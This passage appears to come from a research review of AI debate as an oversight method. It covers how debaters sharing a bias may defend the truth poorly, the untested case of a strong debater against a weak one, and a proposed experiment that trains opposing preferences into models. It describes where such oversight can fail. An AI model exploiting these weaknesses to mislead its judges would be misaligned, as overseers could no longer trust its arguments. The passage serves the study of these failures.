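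Assigning opposite sides guarantees that one debater argues for the truth, but not that it argues well. If both debaters believe the false answer, the one defending the true answer may not know the best evidence for it, or may concede points it should contest. Carro and colleagues partly avoided this problem in their 2026 experiment by requiring debaters to keep to a consistent line of argument and by choosing topics on which they probably knew the facts. In mathematics and programming, both sides can check their work, so a shared bias is less likely to go uncorrected.

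The experiments also leave the role of reasoning ability largely unresolved. Researchers usually give both sides the same model, so they have seldom tested a strong advocate against a weaker opponent, the case where the theory predicts problems. The experiments with human judges also did not compare people of different reasoning ability, although Irving and colleagues' suggestion to give better judges more weight depends on that comparison.

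Researchers could use Howe and Carroll's method of training a preference into a model to test the effect of a shared bias directly. They could train some debaters to favour one kind of answer and others to favour the opposite, then compare debates between models with the same preference to debates between models with opposite preferences, using the same judge and questions with known answers. If the judge were less accurate when the debaters shared a preference, repeating the test with larger models would show whether greater ability makes the problem better or worse.
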